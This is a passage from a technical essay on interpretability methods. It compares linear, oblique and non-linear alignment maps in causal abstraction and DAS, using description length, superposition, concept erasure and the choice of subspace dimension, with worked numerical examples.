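Geiger and colleagues are interested in a broader kind of generalisation. If the two-variable algorithm explains how a child solves the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. An alignment supports this prediction only if new objects set the same internal variable in the same way. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as one with prices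 in another currency. Huang and colleagues didn't use non-linear maps, so their results can't show that such maps would have predicted worse. Geiger and colleagues also note that people and neural networks both seem to learn in ways that favour short descriptions. This is a reason to expect simple algorithms, but it doesn't directly support expecting simple maps.

### Maps that do the computing

An explanation by causal abstraction consists of an algorithm and a map, and a simple algorithm is less impressive if the map does the algorithm's computation. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit for the hierarchical equality task. Its variable L is 1 if the left pair matches and 0 otherwise. Another variable, Y, is 1 if the final answer is "true", and the circuit computes Y from all four objects in a single step. The output copies Y, and no variable records whether the right pair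 matches.

Let φ keep L and replace Y with R, where R is 1 if L and Y are equal and 0 otherwise. The answer is "true" when both pairs match or neither does, so R is 1 exactly when the right pair matches. We can now exchange the left variable, with (A, B, C, C) as the base and (D, D, E, F) as the source:

| Stage | Left variable | Other variable |
|---|---|---|
| Base, in the circuit | L = 0 | Y = 0 |
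| After φ | L = 0 | R = 1 |
| After copying L from the source | L = 1 | R = 1 |
| After the inverse of φ | L = 1 | Y = 1 |

The circuit copies Y and answers "true", as the algorithm predicts. The exchange works for every base and source, so IIA is 100%. But φ computes whether the right pair matches, its inverse computes the new answer, and the circuit only copies the result. If the four cases are equally common, a linear map could score at most 75% here, for the same reason as in the last layer of the hierarchical equality network.

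Geiger and colleagues recognise that some people might feel strongly that this circuit does not implement the algorithm. They accept that it does in a minimal sense, but doubt that the algorithm explains much about the circuit.

Linear maps can also do some of the computation themselves. Suppose a layer holds two numbers in separate coordinates and a later layer adds them. A 45-degree rotation gives one coordinate proportional to their sum and another proportional to their difference. With 3 + 4 as the base and 10 + 2 as the source, replacing the base's sum with the source's and keeping the base's difference of −1 gives 5.5 and 6.5, which the later layer adds to get 12. IIA for the sum is therefore 100% at a layer that has not added anything. Linearity limits the map to weighted sums, which is a strong restriction when the task involves comparisons but a much weaker one when it involves addition.

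### Counting the bits

The minimum description length principle puts both concerns on one scale. It favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the data, including the description of the hypothesis itself. For an alignment map, the data can be the outputs that the algorithm predicts for N interventions. Imagine a sender who has these outputs and a receiver who has only the network and the base and source inputs. The sender transmits φ, the receiver uses it to run the interventions, and the sender corrects any wrong outputs:

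total bits = bits for φ + bits for the corrections.

If there are two possible outputs and a share e of them is wrong, the corrections take about N × H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

This is 0.469 bits per intervention at 90% IIA and 0.081 at 99%, a saving of 0.388.

Suppose a linear map has 90% IIA and takes 2,000 bits to describe. A non-linear map has 99% IIA and takes 10,000 bits to describe in one code and 4,000 in another. Without a map, the sender needs one bit per output if the two possible outputs are equally common.

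| Interventions | No map | Linear map | Non-linear map, 10,000 bits | Non-linear map, 4,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,469 | 10,081 | 4,081 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,690 | 10,808 | 4,808 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 48,900 | 18,079 | 12,079 |

With 1,000 interventions, neither map saves as many bits as it takes to describe. With 10,000, which map gives the shorter total description depends on the code used for the non-linear one. With 100,000, the non-linear map gives the shorter total under both codes. If the non-linear map takes 10,000 bits to describe, its total drops below the linear map's at about 20,600 interventions.

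This dependence on N is awkward because the analyst chooses N. A thousand inputs give a million base-source pairs, but these pairs share inputs, so they are not independent observations. If the analyst counts them all, almost any advantage in IIA that persists as N grows will eventually justify a more complex map.

The total penalises memorising, because a map needs bits for every answer it stores, but it is much less effective against maps that compute the answers themselves. In the circuit above, φ only has to check whether L equals Y, which takes very few bits to write down. If an algorithm is simple enough to be a good explanation, a map that carries it out will often need few bits too.

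### Earlier proposals and their use on alignment maps

Researchers tried similar ideas in the debate over probes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared a real task, labelling parts of speech, with a control task that gave each word a random label. On the word embeddings of ELMo, an early language model, the probe was more accurate on the random labels, at 96.3% against 93.7%. But description length ranked the tasks more sensibly, at 267 kilobits for the random labels and 163 for the real ones. They also trained the probe on growing portions of the data and counted the bits needed to encode each next portion. This second method doesn't require counting bits for the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

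*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that a probe's description length depends on the prior probability assigned to it, so a researcher can "hack" the prior to favour particular probes. The paper also showed that simplicity is a poor goal by itself. When judged only by very simple probes, an encoding that records only a word's identity seemed to contain more grammatical information than BERT. The paper recommended plotting accuracy against complexity and comparing the whole curves.

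Sutter and colleagues did something close to this for alignment maps when they measured IIA with RevNets of increasing size, although they did not express the maps' complexity in bits. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply description length to interpretations of networks in general. They add the complexity of an explanation to the information needed to correct it. They prefer to set a minimum level of faithfulness and then look for the least complex explanation that reaches it, because the researcher has the whole network and not just noisy observations of it.

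Applying this to alignment maps would remove the dependence on N. In the invented example, a minimum IIA of 85% would select the linear map and a minimum of 95% would select the non-linear one. The analyst would have to justify the minimum. Gauderis and colleagues also separate the complexity of describing a network's parts from the complexity of matching those parts to human concepts. An alignment map seems to belong to the second kind, which they regard as subjective and less explored.

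### Simplicity in which language?

The number of bits needed to describe φ depends on the description language, and for any particular non-linear map, one can invent a language that gives it a very short name. Whether a map is linear also depends on the arithmetic. In the circuit above, suppose we write 0 for a match or a "true" answer and 1 for a mismatch or a "false" one. The rule for the right pair is then L + Y modulo 2, so the map that did the computing is linear in this arithmetic.

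The usual reply is that translating between two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the data grow. This does not help the case for linearity. The fixed number may be larger than the difference in description length between the two maps, and with enough data the map with the higher IIA will be preferred anyway.

Activations are also only one way to describe a network's state. If we recorded the two-symbol onion code as the sign of h₁ − h₂ and the remainder, instead of as h₁ and h₂, we could swap the second symbol by copying one coordinate. The information would be the same, and we could rewrite the later layers to give the same outputs.

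A defender of linear maps can answer that the activations are not an arbitrary choice, because layers apply weight matrices to them. Linear maps are therefore simple in terms of the network's operations. This seems to be the best answer, but it relies on the argument from linear readout and shares its limits. An MLP layer also applies a non-linear function, so a small map built from ReLU units is also simple by that standard.

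### Where to stop on the scale

A linear map can have more parameters than a nonlinear one. A general linear map on 4,096 coordinates has about 16.8 million entries, and specifying even a single direction takes 4,096 numbers. The quadratic map that replaces h₂ with h₂ + ch₁² needs only the number c and a choice of two coordinates. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to simplicity because, as Voita and Titov explain, a good code uses few bits for numbers that need little precision. But the counts do show that linearity and simplicity are different properties.

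Some maps are also simpler than linear ones. Naming one neuron out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, far fewer than describing a general direction, so applying Occam's razor strictly would mean giving up a good deal of IIA to stay with single neurons. Quadratic maps and small RevNets, meanwhile, are only somewhat more flexible than linear maps. Simplicity is therefore no reason to stop at linear maps in particular. Stopping there also isn't always safe, since *Parasite Features* (Sutter et al.) found spurious variables with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

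Simplicity is most useful as a tie-breaker. If a linear map and a RevNet have about the same IIA on new inputs, the linear map is preferable under most reasonable codes. A plot of IIA against flexibility can show this without an exact complexity penalty for each map. In the first layer of the hierarchical equality network, IIA rises sharply from neurons to rotations and is then close to its maximum, so the rotation would be preferable under a wide range of penalties.

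In the third layer, however, the RevNet scores far higher than any linear map can. If the linear map reached its limit of 75% and the RevNet 99%, the RevNet would save about 935,000 bits over the 1.28 million interventions that Sutter and colleagues used for fitting. That is probably many more bits than are needed to describe such a small RevNet. Choosing the map with the shorter total description would then favor the RevNet, even though the RevNet computes the comparison itself at that layer.

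## Choosing between orthogonal and oblique maps

An analyst who uses a linear map must also choose between orthogonal maps, which DAS learns, and the larger class of oblique maps. The choice matters when a network stores two features in directions that are not perpendicular. Exchanging one feature's value with an orthogonal map then either leaves part of the old value behind or changes the other feature.

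### Why feature directions overlap

A space with d dimensions contains at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but networks seem to represent far more features than that, which researchers call superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a matrix product. A long vector lists the strength of every feature, and a matrix with more columns than rows compresses it into a shorter activation vector. Each column is one feature's direction, and there are too many columns for all of them to be perpendicular.

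*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) demonstrates superposition with a small network that compresses feature strengths x into h = Wx and reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + c). The network therefore writes and reads each feature along the same direction. Huang and Hahn (2026) use the same design in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. Elhage et al. found that superposition occurs only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero. When a single feature is active, the readouts of the others contain a little interference, which a negative c and the ReLU can remove, but the interference adds up when many features are active.

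The overlap that superposition forces can be small. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, cite a lower limit known as the Welch bound. If n unit vectors share d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two (the absolute value of their dot product) is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

For three features in a plane, this is 0.5. For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, it is about 0.02, or an angle of about 89 degrees. Those are the dimensions of a feature dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Actual features can overlap much more.

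### Reading along one direction and writing along another

To exchange a single coordinate, an orthogonal map uses one unit vector v:

h_new = h_base + v (v·(h_source − h_base)).

It measures the difference between source and base along v and adds the result along v. An oblique map uses two vectors:

h_new = h_base + b (a·(h_source − h_base)), where a·b = 1.

For an interchange intervention on one coordinate of a linear alignment map with matrix A, let a be the corresponding row of A and b the matching column of A⁻¹. The intervention computes the difference between the source and base activations along a, then adds b times that difference to the base activation. Because a·b = 1, the new activation has exactly the source's value along a.

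Suppose two features have directions f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which are 60 degrees apart. The base contains only feature 1, so h_base = f₁, and the source contains only feature 2, so h_source = f₂. Exchanging feature 1 should set it to its value in the source, 0, and keep feature 2 at its value in the base, also 0, so the correct result is (0, 0).

| Exchange | New activation | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
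|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, along f₁ | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Orthogonal, along (0.866, −0.5), which is perpendicular to f₂ | (0.25, 0.433) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Orthogonal, halfway between those two directions | (0.317, 0.183) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Oblique, with a = (1, −0.577) and b = f₁ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The swap along f₁ fails because f₂ has a component of 0.5 along f₁, so the swap counts part of feature 2 as feature 1. Reading along the vector a, which is perpendicular to f₂, avoids this error, but writing along the same vector adds some of feature 2. The oblique swap reads along a but writes along f₁. The difference between source and base is (−0.5, 0.866), and its dot product with a is −1. Adding −1 times f₁ to the base gives (0, 0).

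An exact exchange needs a matrix that leaves f₁ unchanged and sends f₂ to zero. An orthogonal projection does this only if f₁ lies in the exchanged subspace and f₂ is perpendicular to it, so the two features must be perpendicular to each other, however many coordinates are exchanged.

These errors may not lower the IIA. Suppose each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and later layers treat it as present when the dot product of h with its direction is above 0.75. The halfway swap works for all sixteen base-source pairs, because the dot product is at least 0.93 whenever a feature should be present and at most 0.57 whenever it should be absent. The rotation therefore has 100% IIA, even though the strengths after the swap are slightly wrong. If a later layer used the strengths themselves, for example by adding them up, the errors would affect the output.

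### Three features in a plane

Oblique maps cannot separate every set of overlapping features. For example, the directions f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.866) are 120 degrees apart and sum to zero, so f₁ = −f₂ − f₃. A matrix that isolates feature 1 must leave f₁ unchanged and send f₂ and f₃ to zero, but any matrix that sends f₂ and f₃ to zero also sends f₁ to zero. The same argument applies to the other two features, so no linear map can isolate any of the three.

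In general, a linear map can isolate a feature only if its direction is not a weighted sum of the other features' directions. When there are many more features than dimensions, nearly every direction is such a sum. Oblique maps therefore help when directions overlap but are linearly independent, but they don't fully solve superposition. An oblique map may still work on a chosen set of inputs, because it only needs to separate the features that vary across those inputs, and these may be few enough to be linearly independent.

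Treating the features as values of one variable can also help. If only one of the three is ever active, exchanging the whole plane copies the variable correctly. Huang and Hahn argue that such mutual exclusion explains superposition better than sparsity does. For example, the previous token can be only one word at a time, so a network can store the possible words in overlapping directions without confusing them.

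To test this, they trained the toy network on 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. After training, features overlapped within each group, but the two groups occupied perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces. An orthogonal map could therefore exchange one group without affecting the other. This seems to be the best reason to expect orthogonal maps to work. Values of the same variable can overlap without harm, but variables that change independently interfere less if the network keeps them perpendicular.

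GPT-2 Small shows some evidence of this structure. Huang and Hahn split its activations into orthogonal subspaces without specifying which variables to look for. They then exchanged one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how strongly the effect of a known variable was concentrated in a few subspaces. The coefficient is 0 when the effects are equal and approaches 1 when a single subspace has all of the effect. Over five tests, it averaged 0.71 for their subspaces, 0.56 for subspaces built from sparse autoencoder features and 0.21 for random ones. They did not try oblique subspaces, which might have separated the variables better.

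### What orthogonality protects against

An orthogonal exchange never moves the base activation further than the distance between base and source. An oblique exchange can move it up to ‖a‖‖b‖ times that distance. For two features at an angle θ in a plane, this factor is 1/sin θ, which is 1.15 at 60 degrees, 5.8 at 10 degrees and 57 at 1 degree. Small errors in the measured difference grow by the same factor. When directions are nearly parallel, an oblique map can therefore produce activations far from any the network normally produces, even if its IIA is high.

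Oblique maps also have more freedom to fit the data. An orthogonal exchange of k coordinates depends only on a k-dimensional subspace, which takes k(d − k) numbers to specify. An oblique exchange takes twice as many, because the analyst chooses the directions to write along and, separately, the directions to ignore when reading. For one coordinate out of 4,096, that is 8,190 numbers instead of 4,095. This adds little freedom compared with a RevNet, but *Parasite Features* found spurious variables with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

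Orthogonal maps also match the exact symmetry of a residual stream with RMSNorm, but this reason for using them does not apply to every part of a transformer. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying all of a head's queries by any invertible matrix Λ and its keys by the transpose of Λ⁻¹ leaves every attention score unchanged. Angles between directions in the queries or keys, including whether two features are perpendicular, therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. This is still true with rotary position encodings, which many models use, although they allow fewer such changes. An analyst studying queries or keys therefore has little reason to insist on an orthogonal map.

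### The causal inner product

Reading and writing directions are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of d numbers. If h becomes Ah, a writing direction b becomes Ab and a reading direction a becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀa, just as a writing matrix W becomes AW and a reading matrix R becomes RA⁻¹. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting one kind of direction into the other works under every invertible change of coordinates. Converting between them requires choosing an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

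Park and colleagues propose a "causal inner product" for the last layer of a language model, under which two concepts are perpendicular if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. They don't use the ordinary dot product because the unembedding matrix can compensate for any invertible change of coordinates in that layer, so training doesn't favor the dot product over other inner products.

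To compute this inner product, Park and colleagues assume that the values of two such concepts are independent for a randomly chosen word in the vocabulary. Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which describes how much they vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. The inner product of u and w is u·C⁻¹w, and a concept with reading direction r has the writing direction C⁻¹r. Suppose the unembedding vectors have variance 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. For r = (1, 1), the writing direction is (0.25, 1), which is 31 degrees away. The independence assumption leaves d numbers in the inner product undetermined, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest option without a principle that singles it out.

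Their experiments on Llama 2 support the resulting writing directions. The gender direction made "queen" more likely than "king" without affecting capitalisation, measured by the odds of "King" against "king". Most pairs of their 27 concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. This is weaker evidence, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that such perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. The same criticism applies to later work such as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which treats near-zero inner products as a sign that two concepts are separable.

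The causal inner product also suggests a compromise between the two classes of map. If we first multiply the activations by the square root of C, each concept's reading and writing directions coincide. An orthogonal map in these new coordinates is an oblique map in the old ones. Because C comes from the model's weights, the search has no extra parameters to fit. The justification for C covers only the last layer, so an analyst would have to test whether it is useful earlier in the network.

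### Erasing a concept

Research on concept erasure, which removes a concept from a network's activations instead of exchanging it, also supports oblique maps. Erasure aims to stop every linear classifier from predicting the concept better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this happens exactly when the activations have the same mean for every value of the concept.

For a yes-or-no concept, let δ be the difference between the two means. To make the means equal with a one-dimensional edit, we have to remove something along δ, but we are free to choose the direction along which we measure how much to remove. An orthogonal projection measures along δ as well. The LEACE method chooses the direction that changes the activations least on average:

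a = Σ⁻¹δ / (δ·Σ⁻¹δ), with b = δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the 60-degree example, if features 1 and 2 vary independently, this formula gives a = (1, −0.577), the same reading direction that made the exchange exact. If the two features tend to occur together, δ contains some of f₂, and LEACE removes part of feature 2 too.

The paper compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method based on orthogonal projection, by using each to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while erasing a random subspace of the same size had no visible effect. SAL did more damage in all seven models, which suggests that it removed other useful information too. An analyst using SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models rely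 on part-of-speech information. SAL also lacks LEACE's constant term, so the type of projection may not explain the whole gap.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses LEACE, which is an oblique projection, as its main method. It also examines SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the activations and a task label. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) instead starts with an orthogonalised version of LEACE so that its complete edit remains an orthogonal projection.

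This evidence is indirect for alignment maps, because LEACE computes its reading direction from activation statistics without using information about what later layers read, whereas DAS fits its directions to the network's output. Still, the results show that an orthogonal edit can have large side effects in real language models, and that an oblique edit of the same concept can have smaller ones.

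### Oblique maps in networks that count

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) extended DAS from orthogonal matrices to invertible linear maps. They trained small networks to read between 1 and 20 tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. They compared two algorithms for the task. The up-down algorithm keeps one count, which rises while the network reads and falls while it responds. The up-up algorithm counts the tokens read and the responses separately and stops when the counts are equal.

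The results for GRUs, a type of recurrent network, depended on the version of the task. When the response token differed from the tokens read, orthogonal maps gave a higher IIA for up-down than for up-up, which suggests that these networks keep a single count. When the same token was used for both, orthogonal maps gave a fairly low IIA for both algorithms. Oblique maps gave an IIA above 95% for both.

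A small invented network shows how this can happen. Suppose it stores the number of responses still to come in h₁ and the number already given in h₂. It has no separate coordinate for the number of tokens read, but that number is h₁ + h₂. An oblique map can therefore read it along a = (1, 1) and write it along b = (1, 0):

- The base has read 5 tokens and given 2 responses, so h = (3, 2).
- The source has read 9 tokens and given 1 response, so h = (8, 1).
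- The difference along a is 9 − 5 = 4, and adding 4 along b gives (7, 2).

This is the right state after 9 tokens and 2 responses. An orthogonal map could not generally produce it, because changing the number of tokens read moves h along (1, 0), changing the number of responses given moves it along (−1, 1), and these directions are not perpendicular. The oblique map adds two stored numbers to obtain a variable that the network does not store separately.

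Grant and colleagues similarly conclude that an invertible linear map can recover and control the up-down variables in the same-token networks, but they do not conclude that the networks have these variables. They consider oblique maps less useful for identifying which algorithm a network has learned. However, the maps could not fit every algorithm, and for another one they reached 72.2% in the networks with different tokens and 89.4% in those with the same token.

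The experiments also suggest that oblique maps matter less in larger networks. With orthogonal maps, IIA tended to rise as the networks got wider, and Grant and colleagues speculate that variables are more likely to be perpendicular in higher dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. That is 0.22 for 20 dimensions, the width of one of their networks, and 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model.

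### Training features to be almost perpendicular

Another approach is to reduce the overlap between feature directions in the network itself, so that choosing an orthogonal or oblique map makes little difference. Miller and colleagues placed a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features after layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and trained it further with a penalty on this overlap. They then froze the feature directions and fine-tuned the language model around them on mathematical problems.

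One test of interventions used 30 word problems and 12 features that stood for men's names. Whenever the feature for the name in a problem became active, the intervention switched it off and added the feature for another name. Ideally the model would use the new name and still solve the problem. In 3,960 such tests, the new name appeared 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty and 62.2% of the time without a penalty. The accuracy of the answers did not differ significantly.

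Other results were less clear. The share of the original wording that survived the exchange was 0.763 without a penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 with the two milder penalties, and 0.773 with the strictest one. With animals instead of names, the new word appeared in 93.4% of tests with the strictest penalty and 90.6% without one. The model also used only about two thirds as many features with the strictest penalty. In a repeat with Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often.

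These experiments are fairly good evidence that overlap interferes with interventions. They are weaker evidence about which alignment map to use on an ordinary model, because Miller and colleagues changed the model to suit the features. Overlap was highest without the penalty, so ordinary training does not seem to make features as perpendicular as they could be. The experiments also did not test oblique edits, which might have reduced the interference without retraining.

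### When sparse activity makes interference tolerable

If K other features are active at about the same strength as the one we want to read, and their directions are random, the interference is typically about √(K/d) of that strength, where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 4,096, this is 7% for 20 active features and about 50% for 1,000. A layer that only detects whether a feature is present can tolerate 7% interference, so an orthogonal swap would probably work. At 50%, the swap would often give the wrong answer.

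A stricter condition applies in the worst case. Miller and colleagues restate a theorem that an activation determines its features' strengths uniquely if the number of active features is below

½(1 + 1/μ),

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. For the three directions at 120 degrees, μ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the guarantee covers only one active feature. With two, f₁ + f₂ is the same vector as −f₃, and nothing in the activation shows which combination produced it. For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, even the smallest possible μ guarantees uniqueness for at most 24 active features. Real dictionaries overlap more, so the guarantee covers fewer, although most combinations may still be distinguishable in practice.

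Low average activity is not enough to justify an oblique map if the features under study often occur together. Huang and Hahn note that such features can partly cancel each other, which favors storing them in more perpendicular directions. Interference also matters more when later layers use a feature's exact strength, as in the counting networks.

An intervention can create a combination of features that never occurs naturally, even if the features are sparsely active in the original inputs. Suppose the three features at 120 degrees are mutually exclusive, the base contains feature 2 and the source contains feature 1. Copying feature 1 alone would ideally give f₁ + f₂. Later layers never receive this vector on natural inputs, and it looks like a negative amount of feature 3. The analyst should instead exchange the whole variable, so that feature 1 replaces feature 2.

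For variables in the residual stream of a large language model, an orthogonal map is a sensible starting point. An oblique map is worth trying if the orthogonal exchange repeatedly moves the variable only part of the way to its source value, or shifts another variable by an amount that depends on the source. If the oblique map does better, the analyst should report the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between base and source, which is ‖a‖‖b‖ for one coordinate. If the factor is 1.2, two moderately overlapping directions can easily explain the gain in IIA. If it is 50, the map relies on a very small difference between nearly parallel directions, and the result needs much stronger support from new inputs and from tests on competing algorithms.

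## Choosing the dimension of the subspace

An analyst who restricts the alignment map to rotations still has to choose k, the number of the activation vector's d coordinates to exchange. This choice can matter as much as the choice between linear and non-linear maps. If k equals d, the exchange copies the whole source activation, and the rotation makes no difference.

### What changes as k grows

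An orthogonal exchange depends only on the subspace. Listing k vectors that span it takes kd numbers, but k² of these only reflect which spanning vectors we chose. The subspace therefore has kd − k² = k(d − k) free parameters. This number is largest when k is half of d and falls to zero at k = d.

Increasing k also copies more of the source, even if the subspace is random. Suppose base and source differ in one variable, stored along a unit vector f. An exchange with projection P moves the activation along f by a fraction f·Pf of the way from the base value to the source value. For a random subspace, this fraction is k/d on average.

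| k, for d = 4,096 | Free parameters | Average distance a random exchange moves a variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,095 | 0.02% |
| 16 | 65,280 | 0.4% |
| 64 | 258,048 | 1.6% |
| 512 | 1,835,008 | 12.5% |
| 2,048 | 4,194,304 | 50% |
| 4,096 | 0 | 100% |

A linear alignment can have a few thousand free parameters or a few million, depending on the dimension k of the subspace. When the subspace is the whole space (k = d), there is nothing to fit, but a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is least informative. If the variable determines the output by itself, copying the whole activation from the source input produces the output that the algorithm predicts, so a high IIA shows only that the information passes through that site.

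### One direction in a large space

Even a one-dimensional subspace (k = 1) is flexible when d is large. Suppose three activations, (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), are arbitrarily labelled +, − and +. The direction (1, −2, 2) fits these labels because its dot products with the activations are 1, −1 and 1. The direction (−1, 0, 2) fits the labels −, − and +.

If n activations h₁, …, hₙ are linearly independent, the equations a·h₁ = y₁, …, a·hₙ = yₙ have a solution a for any numbers y₁, …, yₙ, so some direction splits the activations correctly under any labelling. In a d-dimensional space, up to d activations are linearly independent if they are in general position, meaning without special relations between them. A set of 400 training pairs contains at most 800 activations, so in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, some direction may fit them under almost any labelling.

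This is an inference from a standard result on linear separability, not a measurement of DAS. Real activations are often not in general position, since similar sentences can produce similar or identical vectors at the same token. DAS is further constrained because it writes along the direction it reads, so moving the activation along that direction has to change the output correctly. Still, a good fit to a few hundred training pairs is weak evidence by itself, even with a single direction.

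### Fixing k in advance

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) used k = 1 throughout *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks. Each task depends on a feature with two values, such as a singular or plural subject, and they reasoned that one direction should be enough for such a feature if the linear representation hypothesis holds. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also uses k = 1. Fixing k at 1 stops the analyst from raising it until the result looks good, but one direction would miss a variable that lies on a circle.

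Mueller and colleagues fixed k separately for each variable in their benchmark. They used 16 for the position of the correct answer and for the carried digit, an eighth of the residual stream for facts about cities, and half of it for the letter of the correct answer, because token embeddings occupy many dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, an eighth is 512 coordinates and half is 2,048, so the modest 64% for a city's country came from exchanging 512 coordinates.

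The map for the answer letter had about 4.2 million free parameters but, on the simpler of the two multiple-choice tasks, only about 300 training examples. DAS and exchanging the whole vector both reached 100% IIA, each in its best layer, so the perfect score is no evidence that the letter has its own subspace. The averages over layers, 94% for DAS and 77% for the whole vector, are better evidence that the choice of subspace mattered.

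### Trying several values

Geiger and colleagues repeated their searches with several values of k. The table shows IIA for algorithms with two variables, each assigned k coordinates.

| Network and layer | Smallest k | Middle k | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality network, layer 1 (k = 1, 2, 8 of 16) | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Equality network, layer 2 (same k) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Equality network, layer 3 (same k) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
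| BERT, layer 9 (k = 64, 128, 256 of 768) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, layer 11 (same k) | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

In the first layer of the equality network, the two variables together use all sixteen coordinates at k = 8. The score of 0.97 at k = 2 is more impressive than the perfect score at k = 8, because the variables leave twelve coordinates untouched.

IIA can fall as k grows, as it does in BERT's eleventh layer. Increasing k, unlike enlarging the class of maps, can lower the best possible IIA, because an exchange of 256 coordinates has to copy all of them, including any that hold other information. In the exclusive-or network with an extra "and" output, for example, exchanging one coordinate worked perfectly and exchanging both failed. The drop in BERT could also come from a less successful search, since each figure is the best of only three runs.

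*Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared subspace dimensions of k = 16, 22 and 32 for addition and subtraction problems given as text or images. It trained each version for the same number of passes through the data, so that differences in training time wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of k. But these values are too close together to show where IIA begins to rise, or whether a single direction would have been enough.

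*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions for a variable that records whether a model's answer is correct. Scores peaked between 1 and 5 dimensions in every model. The peak was slight for GPT-2, whose scores ranged only from 0.735 to 0.762, with 0.751 for one dimension. The scores measured how well a separate classifier worked on stored activations, rather than IIA. The language model never ran with the exchanged values, so the sweep doesn't show how many dimensions the model itself uses.

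### Learning k with Boundless DAS

A full sweep is expensive, because a layer with 1,024 coordinates has 1,024 possible values of k. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation. It numbers the rotated coordinates and gives each variable the ones between two boundaries, b₁ and b₂. Gradient descent needs something it can adjust smoothly, so each coordinate i gets a mask value between 0 and 1:

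mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − i)/β).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is a temperature that controls how sharp the boundaries are. The new value of coordinate i is (1 − mᵢ) times its base value plus mᵢ times its source value.

For example, suppose the boundaries are 0 and 100. At β = 50, the mask is about 0.53 for coordinate 50 and about 0.41 for coordinate 110. A small shift in a boundary changes both masks slightly, so the search gets a signal about whether the shift helps. At β = 0.1, the masks are practically 1 and 0. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, lowered β from 50 to 0.1 during training. For the final evaluation, Boundless DAS rounds every mask to 0 or 1, which leaves an ordinary exchange of about 100 coordinates.

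Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and a 4,096-dimensional stream. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices. One candidate algorithm checks the amount against each price separately and stores each result in a true-or-false variable. This algorithm's best IIA was 0.86, about the same as the model's accuracy of 0.85. An algorithm based on the midpoint between the prices reached only 0.70.

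Wu and colleagues then examined 100 runs. In the runs where the subspace did not shrink to nothing, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the space, and IIA stayed stable as the subspace shrank. This is good evidence that most of the stream was unnecessary. But 5–10% is still about 200 to 410 coordinates, or 0.8 to 1.5 million free parameters, for a variable with two values. The objective they give measures only the error in the output and has no penalty for size, so the learned k need not be the smallest that works. Rerunning the search with k fixed at 1, 4 or 16 would help to determine whether a smaller k is enough.

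An analysis that learns k should report the value it learned. Trinley and colleagues used Boundless DAS to look for three influences on a model's choice of pronoun, such as a tendency to repeat the most recent one. In Gemma 2 9B, their search over layers reached an IIA of 1.00 for two of the three. They don't report the learned values of k, so a reader can't tell whether these exchanges copied a few coordinates or most of the vector. In some of their pairs, the predicted pronoun is also the one that fits the source sentence, so exchanging the whole vector might also score well.

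### Half the residual stream for a carried digit

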